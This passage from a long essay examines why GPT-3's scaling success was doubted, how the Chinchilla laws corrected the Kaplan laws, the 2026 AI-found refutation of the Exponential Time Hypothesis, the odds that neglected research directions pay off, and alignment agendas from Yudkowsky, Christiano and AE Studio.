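OpenAI put the paper online on 28 May 2020 with no publicity, and few researchers showed much interest. Two years later, Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many had scoffed at such an expensive way to get moderately better scores, and that the consensus had been "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper".

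That phrase came from nost, who was disappointed specifically by the tests because he thought they could not reveal what the model knew. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT model 500 times smaller. As nost pointed out, either GPT-3 could do far more than prompting revealed, or the extra parameters had added very little. The comparison was a fair reason to doubt that the benchmark scores were evidence for scaling, although BERT, unlike GPT-3, needed separate training for each task.

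Gwern was surprised too, although he followed the subject closely. He had taken the results of Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG as a sign that the scaling curves were starting to bend, and had thought it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters. So the evidence published before May 2020 did not make GPT-3's success obvious, even to a sympathetic reader of the scaling papers.

Opinion changed once OpenAI let outsiders use the model that summer and they began to share the poems and code it wrote. In December the paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop on large language models found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. By then, according to Gwern, researchers were also saying they had expected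 it all along.

DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper. Meta released the first published copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, in May 2022, two years after the paper. Its final training run cost an estimated $1.7 million. Ben Cottier, who wrote the Rethink Priorities study, has since said that he would probably no longer count OPT-175B as a successful replication. His best guess was that if OpenAI had published neither the scaling laws nor GPT-3, another laboratory would have found one or the other within six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

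## What research since 2020 says about the doubts over scaling

Laboratories that imitated GPT-3 also copied the mistake of putting most extra compute into a larger model and little into more text, as Kaplan and colleagues had advised. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, the same number as the smaller GPT-3. Microsoft and Nvidia then trained a model with 530 billion parameters on slightly fewer.

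### Too many parameters, too little text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the advice at DeepMind by training over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one experiment they fixed nine compute budgets and tried several model sizes for each. A larger model had to stop after fewer tokens to stay within the budget, so the loss was lowest at some size in the middle. They also fitted all their results to the formula

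loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks with more text. Under this formula, the best model size grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), which is a square root if α and β are equal.

Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods gave exponents for model size from 0.46 to 0.50, so model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. With 1,000 times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would train a model about 170 times larger on six times the text, while Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both about 32-fold.

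They tested this with Chinchilla, a model that used the same compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it got 67.5% right, over seven percentage points more than Gopher. Because it was smaller, it also took less compute to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule of thumb as 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. By that rule, OpenAI should have spent GPT-3's compute on a model with about 51 billion parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens.

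Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning rate for the disagreement. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had timed this for runs of about 130 billion tokens, so shorter runs ended while the rate was still high. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing Kaplan and colleagues' result and then correcting the suspected flaws one at a time. The table gives the exponent linking the best model size to compute on one of their two datasets.

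| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Similar to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 |
| Also counting the arithmetic in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also with a shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate, with settings tuned for each model size | 0.50 |

Lowering the learning rate made little difference. Leaving out the last layer mattered more, because it understated the amount of arithmetic by about 10% for larger models and 90% for the smallest. This made the best model size seem to grow too fast. Kaplan and colleagues also gave every model the same long warm-up, an opening period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, and small models needed extra text to get through it. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, simulated results at Kaplan and colleagues' model sizes and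 also found that how parameters were counted affected which formula fitted better.

These flaws were worst in small models, and many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had under 100 million parameters. They applied a rule based on quirks of small models to models a thousand times larger. The same mistake largely explains their prediction that the laws would break down not far beyond GPT-3's compute, which was the technical reason to hesitate in 2020.

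Researchers still dispute the best ratio. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines the two earlier ones. At the largest current budgets, its recommended ratio differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100. Developers also depart from the ratio on purpose, because a small model trained on extra text costs less to use.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people in the field about their own opinions and their guesses about what others in the field believed. In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey. The reported results cover the 327 who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all such authors.

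One statement held that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, given the compute and data that could exist this century. Only 17% of respondents agreed or weakly agreed. On average, they had expected 47% to do so, the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement in the survey. Half thought that explicit representations of language structure would be necessary for some important problems, which was more than respondents had predicted.

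The survey overrepresented Americans (58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the field's main professional association), and 73% of respondents worked in academia. It undercounted people at companies, where belief in scaling may have been more common. Respondents made their predictions in 20-point bands, so the 47% is approximate. Still, only a severe bias would produce a gap of 30 points.

Researchers outside the 17% could reject a claim about "any important problem" and still want to train much larger models, and 57% agreed that recent large-scale work was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. The gap between actual and predicted agreement matters more for the efficient-market argument, which assumes that we can tell what a field thinks. These researchers read each other's papers and went to the same conferences, yet they badly misjudged how many colleagues shared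 a view. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in the same months, Gwern considered scaling a minority position whose opponents wrongly thought they were outnumbered.

Nobody ran a comparable survey in 2019, so we can't tell whether researchers misjudged one another in the same way before GPT-3.

### Gains that grow with compute

According to one earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of this gain. They took a small Transformer, reversed one design choice at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most choices had reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes between an LSTM and a modern Transformer together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, far less than 22,000.

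They then repeated some comparisons at several sizes, with models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The refinements made to the Transformer since 2017 were worth about the same at every size, and so was a newer rule for adjusting the weights. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew, from 7.9-fold at a loss that quite small models can reach to 29-fold at a lower loss. This was an important exception to the 2017 Baidu study's finding that a new design usually improves results by a fixed proportion.

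Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the compute budgets of 2023. They added a 3.7-fold gain, which they calculated, for Chinchilla's balance of model size and training text, plus the smaller gains that did not depend on scale. The total was a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, or nearly twelve doublings. Just over ten of those doublings, or 88%, came from the two changes whose value grows with compute. In small experiments, the total gain since 2012 might be only 20-fold.

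The 88% is extrapolated from models thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, and it is sensitive to the slope measured for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. Some of the growing gap may therefore reflect how little effort researchers put into scaling LSTMs.

If the trend is even roughly right, a group that compared the two designs at one small size would have seen a useful improvement but missed most of its value. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods could do worse in small tests and better in large ones. Patel and Han (2026) may have found an example in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. In their small training runs, the Pile, a large and varied text collection, gave worse results than a much smaller set of web pages, but they expect it to give better results in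 larger runs.

A disappointing result from one small experiment is therefore weak evidence against a research direction. But advocates of bad ideas can also say that their experiments were too small, so anyone who makes this argument should have to show that their method gains on its rivals as models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues saw such a trend in models that a university can afford to train. But Kaplan and colleagues also measured a trend across sizes and were misled by it.

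### The dispute in late 2026

In early 2020 critics doubted that larger models would gain much beyond fluency. By 2025 language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the models of 2026 are far stronger. This progress took more than enlarging GPT-3. After *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text, developers now train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, often writing out a long chain of reasoning, and a program grades the result. Training then makes the steps of successful attempts more likely.

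The evidence on how much each kind of improvement contributed is rough. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although such models cost more to run. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning. To study pretraining, they combined model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. They used small models and mostly multiple-choice tests, and they think the newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

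Brown and colleagues' forecast that pure prediction would hit limits has held up well, but the stronger claim that text prediction was the wrong foundation has not. Reinforcement learning can reward correct answers only if the model sometimes produces them, and on hard problems it does so because of pretraining.

Richard Sutton rejects this defence. In September 2025 he told Patel that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and that it doesn't learn from surprises during use. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to replace language models. When Patel asked why such a system could not start from a language model, Sutton answered that researchers could always have started from human knowledge, but in practice they became attached to it and lost to methods that scaled better. He accepted that mathematics is different, because a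 model can have the goal of finding a proof. His objection is therefore strongest for tasks with no quick way to check an answer.

Ilya Sutskever's doubts are notable because he was one of the main believers in scale at OpenAI. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that research now mattered most again. The supply of text is finite, and he did not believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything. He thought the basic problem was that models generalise far worse than people. He also said companies had liked scaling so much because it was a low-risk investment, whereas nobody can promise a return on research into new ideas.

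Sutskever still supports using large amounts of compute. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported in July that his company, Safe Superintelligence, planned to increase its compute tenfold within a year because its research was now "worth scaling". The company has no product, so outsiders can't yet judge the research. Patel and Han leave open whether text written by models can make up for the limited supply of human text, but they see no particular reason to expect progress to stall.

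Both men are arguing about what to scale next. Even if they are right, the sceptics of 2019 could still have been wrong to expect little from larger language models.

### Who was wrong at the time

Most university researchers lacked the means to test scaling, so it was reasonable for them to work on other things. Some, however, announced that scaling had nearly reached its limit. Bisk and colleagues based this claim on one small gain, three months after Kaplan and colleagues had published smooth trends over a far wider range of model sizes. That was a misreading of the evidence then available, but an understandable one, because nobody could yet say which abilities a lower loss would bring.

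Google, Microsoft and DeepMind have less of an excuse. Holding back was not a mistake before 2017, because the Transformer did not exist and nobody had measured the power laws. But by 2019 at the latest, these companies had the Transformer, the published trends and enough money to run a test. Not running one was a mistake even given what was known then, though it did not last long, since DeepMind was training Gopher by the end of 2020.

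OpenAI chose the right direction but divided its compute badly between model size and training data, and its rivals did the same for almost two years. They could afford to check the division, since they were about to spend millions of dollars on single training runs, and the Baidu study's contrary result gave them a reason to. This error by the believers in scaling made their models more expensive than necessary.

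## Neglected directions that failed, and what two successes can prove

People retell the histories of neural networks and scaling because both succeeded. To judge what we can infer about an idea from a field's indifference to it, we also need to examine the unpopular directions whose supporters were just as committed but turned out to be wrong, or at least have produced no results yet.

### Four bets that have not paid off

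Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give computers common sense, was itself a bet on scale. He planned to write down knowledge of the world as statements of logic and have a program combine them to reach conclusions. *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) calls this a very classic approach. By 1995 his team had spent a person-century on the project and entered about a million statements by hand (Lenat, 1995, *CYC*). Lenat expected a "knowledge pump" to start once Cyc contained enough knowledge. Cyc would then learn by reading ordinary text and run its own scientific experiments.

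Cyc never began learning on its own. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) estimates that the project took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and produced about 30 million statements. In 2016 a company called Lucid was trying to sell the technology, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project to find patients for clinical studies at the Cleveland Clinic. Liu concludes that there is still no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc, and that Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse.

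Lenat's team entered roughly 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995, and the average over the whole project was about 15,000. The cost of enlarging Cyc therefore rose almost in proportion to the number of people working on it, while language models could grow using cheaper chips and free text. Cyc also had no measure like a language model's loss that outsiders could use to judge whether enlarging it was helping.

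Genetic programming starts with random computer programs, keeps those that do best on a task, and combines and mutates them to make the next generation. John Koza of Stanford promoted it from around 1990 as a way to get computers to solve problems without being told how, and ran it on a cluster of 1,000 processors. By 2003 he counted 36 results that he thought matched human work, many of them circuits that engineers had already patented. It remains useful for finding formulas that fit data, but it did not lead to general AI. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve have revived part of the idea, using a language model to write the mutations.

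Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm, started Numenta in 2005. He believed that the whole neocortex runs one algorithm and that copying it would produce intelligent machines. Numenta's software learned sequences and could detect unusual readings in streams of data, but it never competed with deep learning on the main benchmarks. By 2023 the company was selling software that ran Transformers faster on ordinary processors. A separate non-profit has since taken over the brain-inspired research.

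Capsule networks are the most awkward case for simply backing the people who were right last time, because Geoffrey Hinton championed them. A capsule is a group of units that reports the position and angle of part of an object, and the network detects the whole object when the predictions from its parts match. In 2017, a capsule network built by Hinton and two colleagues misread only 25 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. On small colour photographs its error rate was about 10.6%, when the best convolutional networks were below 4%. Researchers found capsules slow and hard to scale up, and few use them now.

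Some of these directions may yet work. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes a similar case, spiking networks, whose units respond only to changes in their inputs, as biological neurons do. Researchers have proposed them since the 1990s, but they never caught on, largely because they are poorly suited to ordinary hardware. Nobody can say whether they would succeed on better-suited hardware, as neural networks did on graphics chips.

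We also can't estimate a failure rate from four famous disappointments. People remember them because they were ambitious or had well-known founders, and nobody writes about most directions that fail. A fair estimate would need a list of directions drawn up in, say, 1995, before anyone knew how they would turn out.

### How likely is an unworked direction to be good?

Even without such a list, we can work out how the answer depends on the missing numbers. Suppose there are 100 candidate directions, 10 of them good, and researchers neglect 20% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones.

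| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on | 8 | 9 |
| Unworked | 2 | 81 |

An unworked direction is then good with probability 2/83, or about 2.4%. For a direction that people do work on, the figure is 8/17, or 47%. These inputs are invented, but they show why two successes prove so little. Someone who went back through this field's history looking for good ideas that it had passed over would find two, and could write a stirring account of both without ever meeting the other 81. (Neural networks and scaling always had some supporters, but the sums are the same if "unworked" means "left to a small minority".)

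The two cases show that the 20% in the example cannot be zero in real life, because researchers sometimes pass over good directions, even for years. The answer depends just as much on how many bad directions they pass over, which the two cases don't show.

Now suppose that the field has no good testbeds, so researchers can't show which directions are good, and 60% of the good ones go unworked instead of 20%. There are then six good directions among 87 unworked ones, and the probability that an unworked direction is good rises to about 6.9%. That is almost three times as high, but still below the 10% we would give a direction without knowing whether anyone worked on it.

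The general rule is easiest to see in odds:

odds after = odds before × (share of good directions unworked ÷ share of bad directions unworked).

The prior odds that a direction is good are 1 to 9. In the original example, the ratio in brackets is 0.2/0.9, which lowers the odds to 2 to 81. If researchers could not tell good directions from bad ones, the two shares would be equal and the probability would stay at 10%. It rises above 10% only if the field neglects good directions more often than bad ones. This could happen if, for example, good directions tended to need expensive machines or to produce results too late to help anyone's career. But when the field neglects 90% of bad directions, the probability would reach only 11% even if the field neglected every good one.

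So an explanation of why a field is indifferent to a direction can weaken the evidence against that direction, but is hardly ever evidence in its favor. That has to come from elsewhere, such as results that improve steadily with size. If the odds that a direction is good are 2 to 81, raising them to even takes evidence about 40 times as likely to appear if the direction is good as if it is bad. If missing testbeds explain the indifference, a factor of 13.5 is enough.

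### Why one more researcher may still be worth it

A direction can be unlikely to succeed and still be the best place for one more researcher, because the value of an extra researcher depends on what the others will do anyway. Suppose each researcher on a good direction halves the remaining chance that everyone will miss the discovery. If an unworked direction has a 2.4% chance of being good, its first researcher adds 2.4% × ½, or 1.2 percentage points, to the chance of a discovery. If a popular direction has a 47% chance of being good, its tenth researcher adds 47% × 1/1,024, or about 0.05 points. The researcher who chooses the unworked direction therefore adds about 26 times as much, but will almost certainly fail.

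The advantage disappears if the popular direction isn't crowded, since a fifth person joining four adds about 1.5 points. It also disappears if a lone researcher can't make progress on the neglected direction. One person with a desktop computer could improve a digit reader in 1995, but could have done very little to test GPT-3 in 2019. "Nobody works on this" is an argument about the value of extra effort, and it only applies to directions that a lone researcher can afford to try.

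### Should a field spread its bets?

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher applied this reasoning to whole communities. He argued that a field often does best if some of its members pursue a method that they all consider less likely to work. Suppose that one of two methods is right, that there is an 80% chance it is the first, and that ten researchers each halve the chance of missing the answer, as before.

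| On the likelier method | On the other method | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 79.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 89.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.5% |

If all ten care only about using the method most likely to be right, they all choose the first. Kitcher noticed that ambition helps spread them out. When the winners share the credit equally, someone who switches to the second method can expect 10% of a prize, compared with 8% for staying with the first. A second person who switched would expect only 7.5%, so nine people stay with the first method and one works on the second. Competition for credit gets this field about halfway to the best result.

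Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg later objected that such models assume researchers know far too much. The ten researchers must know how promising each method is and how many colleagues have chosen it. When Muldoon and Weisberg let simulated scientists see less of what others were doing, the scientists divided their labour less effectively. The 2022 survey of language researchers showed that real researchers have a limited view too.

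In Kevin Zollman's 2010 model, scientists don't know which of two methods is better. Each uses the one that currently looks better, sees how often it works, and shares the results with certain colleagues. If everyone sees all the results immediately, a run of bad luck can persuade them all to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Some scientists keep using the better method for longer if some groups are out of touch with each other or if some scientists are stubborn. Zollman's example was the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, which most doctors dropped after a large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria. Two Australian doctors revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize.

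He called this *transient diversity* because it has to end. When the scientists in his model were both stubborn and isolated, they could disagree for too long to settle on the better method. This fairly describes Cyc, whose team was deeply committed to its approach and secretive for four decades. Hinton's and LeCun's groups were also stubborn, but they published, entered contests and used their opponents' benchmarks.

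Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran Zollman's model in 2017 with other settings. They found that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, with few scientists, small samples and little difference between the methods. Otherwise it mostly slows everyone down. The models therefore give little support for isolating research groups, and more for paying a few people to keep a method going after a disappointing result, especially if the test was small. Fishman and Hancox-Li add a reason specific to machine learning, where research becomes path-dependent once one design dominates, and the field may lose the variety of methods it would need to change course.

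### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theoretical computer science nearly meets the conditions of the efficient-market argument, yet in October 2026 one of the field's central assumptions turned out to be wrong.

The assumption concerned *3-SAT*, a logic puzzle in which you must decide whether n yes/no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition requires at least one of up to three settings, such as "A is yes, or B is no, or C is yes". Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some constant c above zero.

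OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms found by AI. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2^(c × n × log log n/√log n), where c is a constant. The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. With logarithms to base two, log log n/√log n is still 0.31 when n is 2¹⁰²⁴, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

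Researchers believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) largely because no one had found faster algorithms. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, pointed out that after more than 50 years of effort the best methods barely improved on brute force. This is the efficient-market argument applied to algorithms. But if the belief discourages people from trying, the later lack of faster algorithms is much weaker evidence than the earlier failures.

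The best sign that it did put people off comes from a neighbouring problem, Cluster Editing, which asks whether adding or removing at most k links can turn a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen conjectured that it had an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in k. Other researchers soon showed that ETH ruled this out, and for more than a decade the fastest known method took about 1.62ᵏ steps. Within weeks of ETH's refutation, Firbas and Sorge (2026) proved the conjecture in *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time*.

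They did it with a theorem that turns any sufficiently fast 3-SAT algorithm into a fast one for Cluster Editing. The theorem does not depend on ETH being false, so someone could have looked for it years earlier. But while people believed ETH, the theorem would have seemed useless for this purpose, because they thought no 3-SAT algorithm could be fast enough. This suggests why nobody proved it earlier, though it doesn't show that anyone considered the idea and gave up.

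For 3-SAT itself, the evidence points the other way. Some researchers doubted ETH, and they had a strong incentive to look for a refutation because it would have made its discoverer famous. Ryan Williams, whose slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* list faster 3-SAT as an open question, once gave a 20% probability that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That would make ETH false, so he must have thought ETH had at least a 20% chance of being false. Fortnow thought Williams's estimate was nearly 20 points too high (Computational Complexity, 2018). In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), he had written that nobody could be completely sure of such assumptions but that researchers were unlikely to disprove them soon.

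However, experiments could not have given them a hint. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that the approach behind Anthropic's version gains nothing below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. There was no equivalent of a learning curve, so only a proof could show anything. Yet the proof did not have to be very complicated. Two researchers posted simpler versions within days, and Cook reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Simplifying a proof is much easier than finding one, but these short versions make it harder to argue that the result was beyond human reach.

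About two years after Bill Gasarch wrote that he believed three such hardness assumptions, all three were refuted within a month. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), he scores himself one out of four, because a fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, had been proved. This record doesn't show that expert consensus in the field is usually wrong, because false hardness assumptions are easier to settle than true ones. One algorithm is enough to refute a claim that a problem is hard, while Computational Complexity notes that proving it means ruling out infinitely many algorithms. The assumptions settled so far are a skewed sample, and so are the two cases of neural networks and scaling.

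The mistake didn't wreck the field either. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues say that hundreds if not thousands of results rested on ETH, and show that many survive almost unchanged under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. Boaz Barak had argued for working from unproven conjectures in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (2012), because science can suffer from too much scepticism. Believing ETH was reasonable on the evidence of the time, and for 3-SAT it was probably an error only in hindsight. There is a stronger case that researchers erred at the time on problems like Cluster Editing, where they could have spent a few months exploring what would follow if ETH were false.

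## Alignment agendas defended by analogy to neural networks

People were drawing lessons for AI safety from the history of neural networks before neural networks had succeeded. In November 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that single-layer networks dated from 1957 and, by his reckoning, backpropagation from 1974. Had he not known the history, he would have guessed that the step between them took a few hours, or three days at most, rather than seventeen years. If such simple mathematics could take that long, he argued, people who expected AI in thirty years had no excuse for putting off the theory of how to make it safe. His date for backpropagation is debatable, because control theorists had the basic idea by the early 1960s, but an earlier date helps his case, since it means the idea existed for even longer before most neural network researchers took it up.

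### Yudkowsky's doubts

Critics now quote the same essay, Yudkowsky's *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, against him. In it he attacked the sales pitch that researchers should build neural networks because logic-based AI had failed for decades. He replied that one method's failure is no evidence for another, because there are far more than two methods. He added that neural networks had also been "failing" for 30 years, though he thought this proved nothing by itself. The summary that MinibearRex (2012) reposted in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* includes only the main point, that logical and connectionist AI are two designs out of many.

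Some of Yudkowsky's other remarks seem less neutral. In 2007 he mocked outsiders for proposing neural networks as a revolutionary new idea after three decades in which they had not produced general intelligence. In 2008 he wrote that a network trained by backpropagation resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He also listed running neural networks on powerful computers among the ways people convince themselves they can build AI without understanding intelligence. When a commenter defended Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, Yudkowsky said that he was no fan of neurons himself.

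Yudkowsky's readers have argued for years about whether he was wrong or has been misread. Defenders say he was attacking the bad argument that a network must be intelligent because it looks like a brain, and that one can reject this argument without rejecting its conclusion. They add that the networks of 2007 lacked much of what later made the approach work. Critics reply that a writer who expected neural networks to succeed would have been less likely to make these remarks than one who didn't. Some defenders suggest that he would have kept quiet if he had expected them to succeed, because he thought they would be hard to make safe. The critics answer that he could then have said nothing at all, or published a cryptographic hash of his prediction and revealed the prediction later. In one exchange, a defender conceded that the remarks count against Yudkowsky's sense of what would work, though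 not necessarily against his sense of what could be made safe.

The critics have the better case, and Yudkowsky has granted most of it. In 2023 he told interviewers that GPT-4 had taken this approach further than he had expected, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. His doubts were still reasonable in 2008, when the results were unimpressive and most machine learning researchers shared them. Gwern, who defends him on other points, says that almost everyone who looked at neural networks then, including Gwern, got the timing wrong.

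One of Yudkowsky's objections from that year has held up much better. He wrote that nobody using a neural network knows how it reaches its decisions, and that the people who perfected these networks had not been thinking about long-term safety. He feared that the field would develop powerful methods that could not produce safe AI unless researchers redid decades of work. That worry becomes more pressing if neural networks are strong.

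One critic extends the dispute to alignment, seeing the same style of reasoning in Yudkowsky's later claim that AI systems will not acquire human-like values because they lack the brain's evolved machinery. The critic argues that this reasoning failed to predict the rise of neural networks, so it may also be too pessimistic about their values. That is a fair reason to trust Yudkowsky's intuitions less, but it does not rebut his arguments, because a network can match human abilities without sharing human aims.

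His doubts also did not stop his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), from preparing for neural networks. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes a 2016 project for the case in which future general AI has much in common with the machine learning systems of that time.

### Christiano's bet on known methods

In November 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a stronger case for working on that possibility. He used the term *prosaic AGI* for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that developers could build without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. *Prosaic alignment* is the attempt to align such systems.

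Christiano thought one lesson of the previous 30 years was that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power do surprisingly well compared with approaches that require understanding how to think. He suggested that someone in 1990, if forced to describe how AGI might work, could easily have given a 10% to 20% probability to the kind of system he had in mind. He claimed only a reasonable chance of prosaic AGI, more than 10%, but argued that this was enough to make aligning it a priority.

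1. If developers build AGI from known methods, they may learn little along the way that makes alignment easier. Waiting for the finished system would then gain researchers little.
2. Uncertainty about the design limits what they can gain by waiting. If the likeliest design has a one-in-four chance of being right, work on it today is useful a quarter of the time, so waiting for certainty makes each hour at most four times as productive.
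3. Early work matters most if AGI comes soon, and if it comes soon, developers have probably built it with known methods.

Some researchers at MIRI believed that nobody could align a prosaic AGI and that safe AI required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that proving this impossible requires ruling out every solution anyone might think of, and that their arguments did not come close to doing that. If they were right, demonstrating it convincingly would still be valuable, because it would show that governments and companies had to coordinate to avoid building such systems.

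He got some details wrong. He expected prosaic AGI to come mainly from reinforcement learning, but developers first trained language models to predict text and added large amounts of reinforcement learning later. His argument still holds because it did not depend on his knowing in 2016 which design would succeed. A researcher defending one particular neglected agenda usually has to make a much stronger claim.

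### AE Studio's neglected approaches

The software consultancy AE Studio has built an alignment agenda around neglected ideas. It had planned to spend its profits on brain-computer interfaces, hoping to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment, but decided that this would probably take too long. In 2023 it published ten alternative ideas, including copying the mechanisms that make people cooperative, using brain recordings as a training signal, and lobbying governments to fund alignment research.

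AE Studio argued that the range of plausible directions is vast, that researchers have explored little of it, and that the popular agendas may all be stuck near the same mediocre solutions. It also wrote that breakthroughs often seem implausible or heretical until they work. The parallel with neural networks is only implied here. AE Studio does explicitly argue that brain-based approaches will probably help make AI safe because they have generally succeeded in making it more capable. That argument leaves out the brain-inspired approaches that did not succeed, such as Numenta's and, so far, spiking networks.

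A companion essay, AE Studio's *Neglect*, tries to show mathematically that experts throw away good ideas. It treats a plan as a chain of 1,000 links, each with a 0.5% chance of being weak, so the chance that the whole chain holds is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.66%. Experts inspect every link and misjudge 2% of them. They flag about 25 links as weak, and four in five of those flags are false alarms. The essay infers that people who discard a plan because of a weak link are usually making a mistake.

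The inference fails because what holds for a single step need not hold for the whole plan. A plan with five flawed steps fails even if the experts also flagged twenty sound ones. On the essay's own numbers, experts who rejected every flagged plan would be right more than 99% of the time, though they would deserve little credit, since they would flag practically every plan, good or bad. The essay's better argument, made in passing, is that a 0.66% chance of saving humanity is worth pursuing. That is true, but it applies equally to every other plan with the same odds.

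AE Studio's best-known result so far is *self-other overlap*. The researchers train a language model so that its internal activations when reasoning about itself become more like those when reasoning about someone else, without making it worse at its tasks. In people, similar overlap in the brain seems to go with kindness, and the researchers hope overlap will make models more honest.

The obvious danger is that the model will confuse itself with other people. Mike Vaiana of AE Studio describes a test for this in which the model has seen an expensive object in one room and a character called Bob has seen it in another. A well-trained model should still keep the two viewpoints apart. AE Studio's *AE and AI Alignment* lists a paper on networks that learn to predict their own internal states, and reports that the agenda has made other alignment researchers more receptive to neglected approaches.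 According to an AE Studio timeline, Yudkowsky called the studio's work "not obviously stupid".

Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an outside summary, estimates that the equivalent of 15 full-time people work on the agenda. In late 2026 the company defended the agenda by saying that it takes "many shots on goal". If each idea independently has a 1% chance of success, ten ideas have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one success, and a hundred have a 63% chance. But 15 people divided among ten ideas is only 1.5 people per idea, and among a hundred it is 0.15. The ideas may also share an assumption, such as that what works on today's models will work on much stronger ones, in which case they will all fail if it is false.

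### Theory, the brain and the Bitter Lesson

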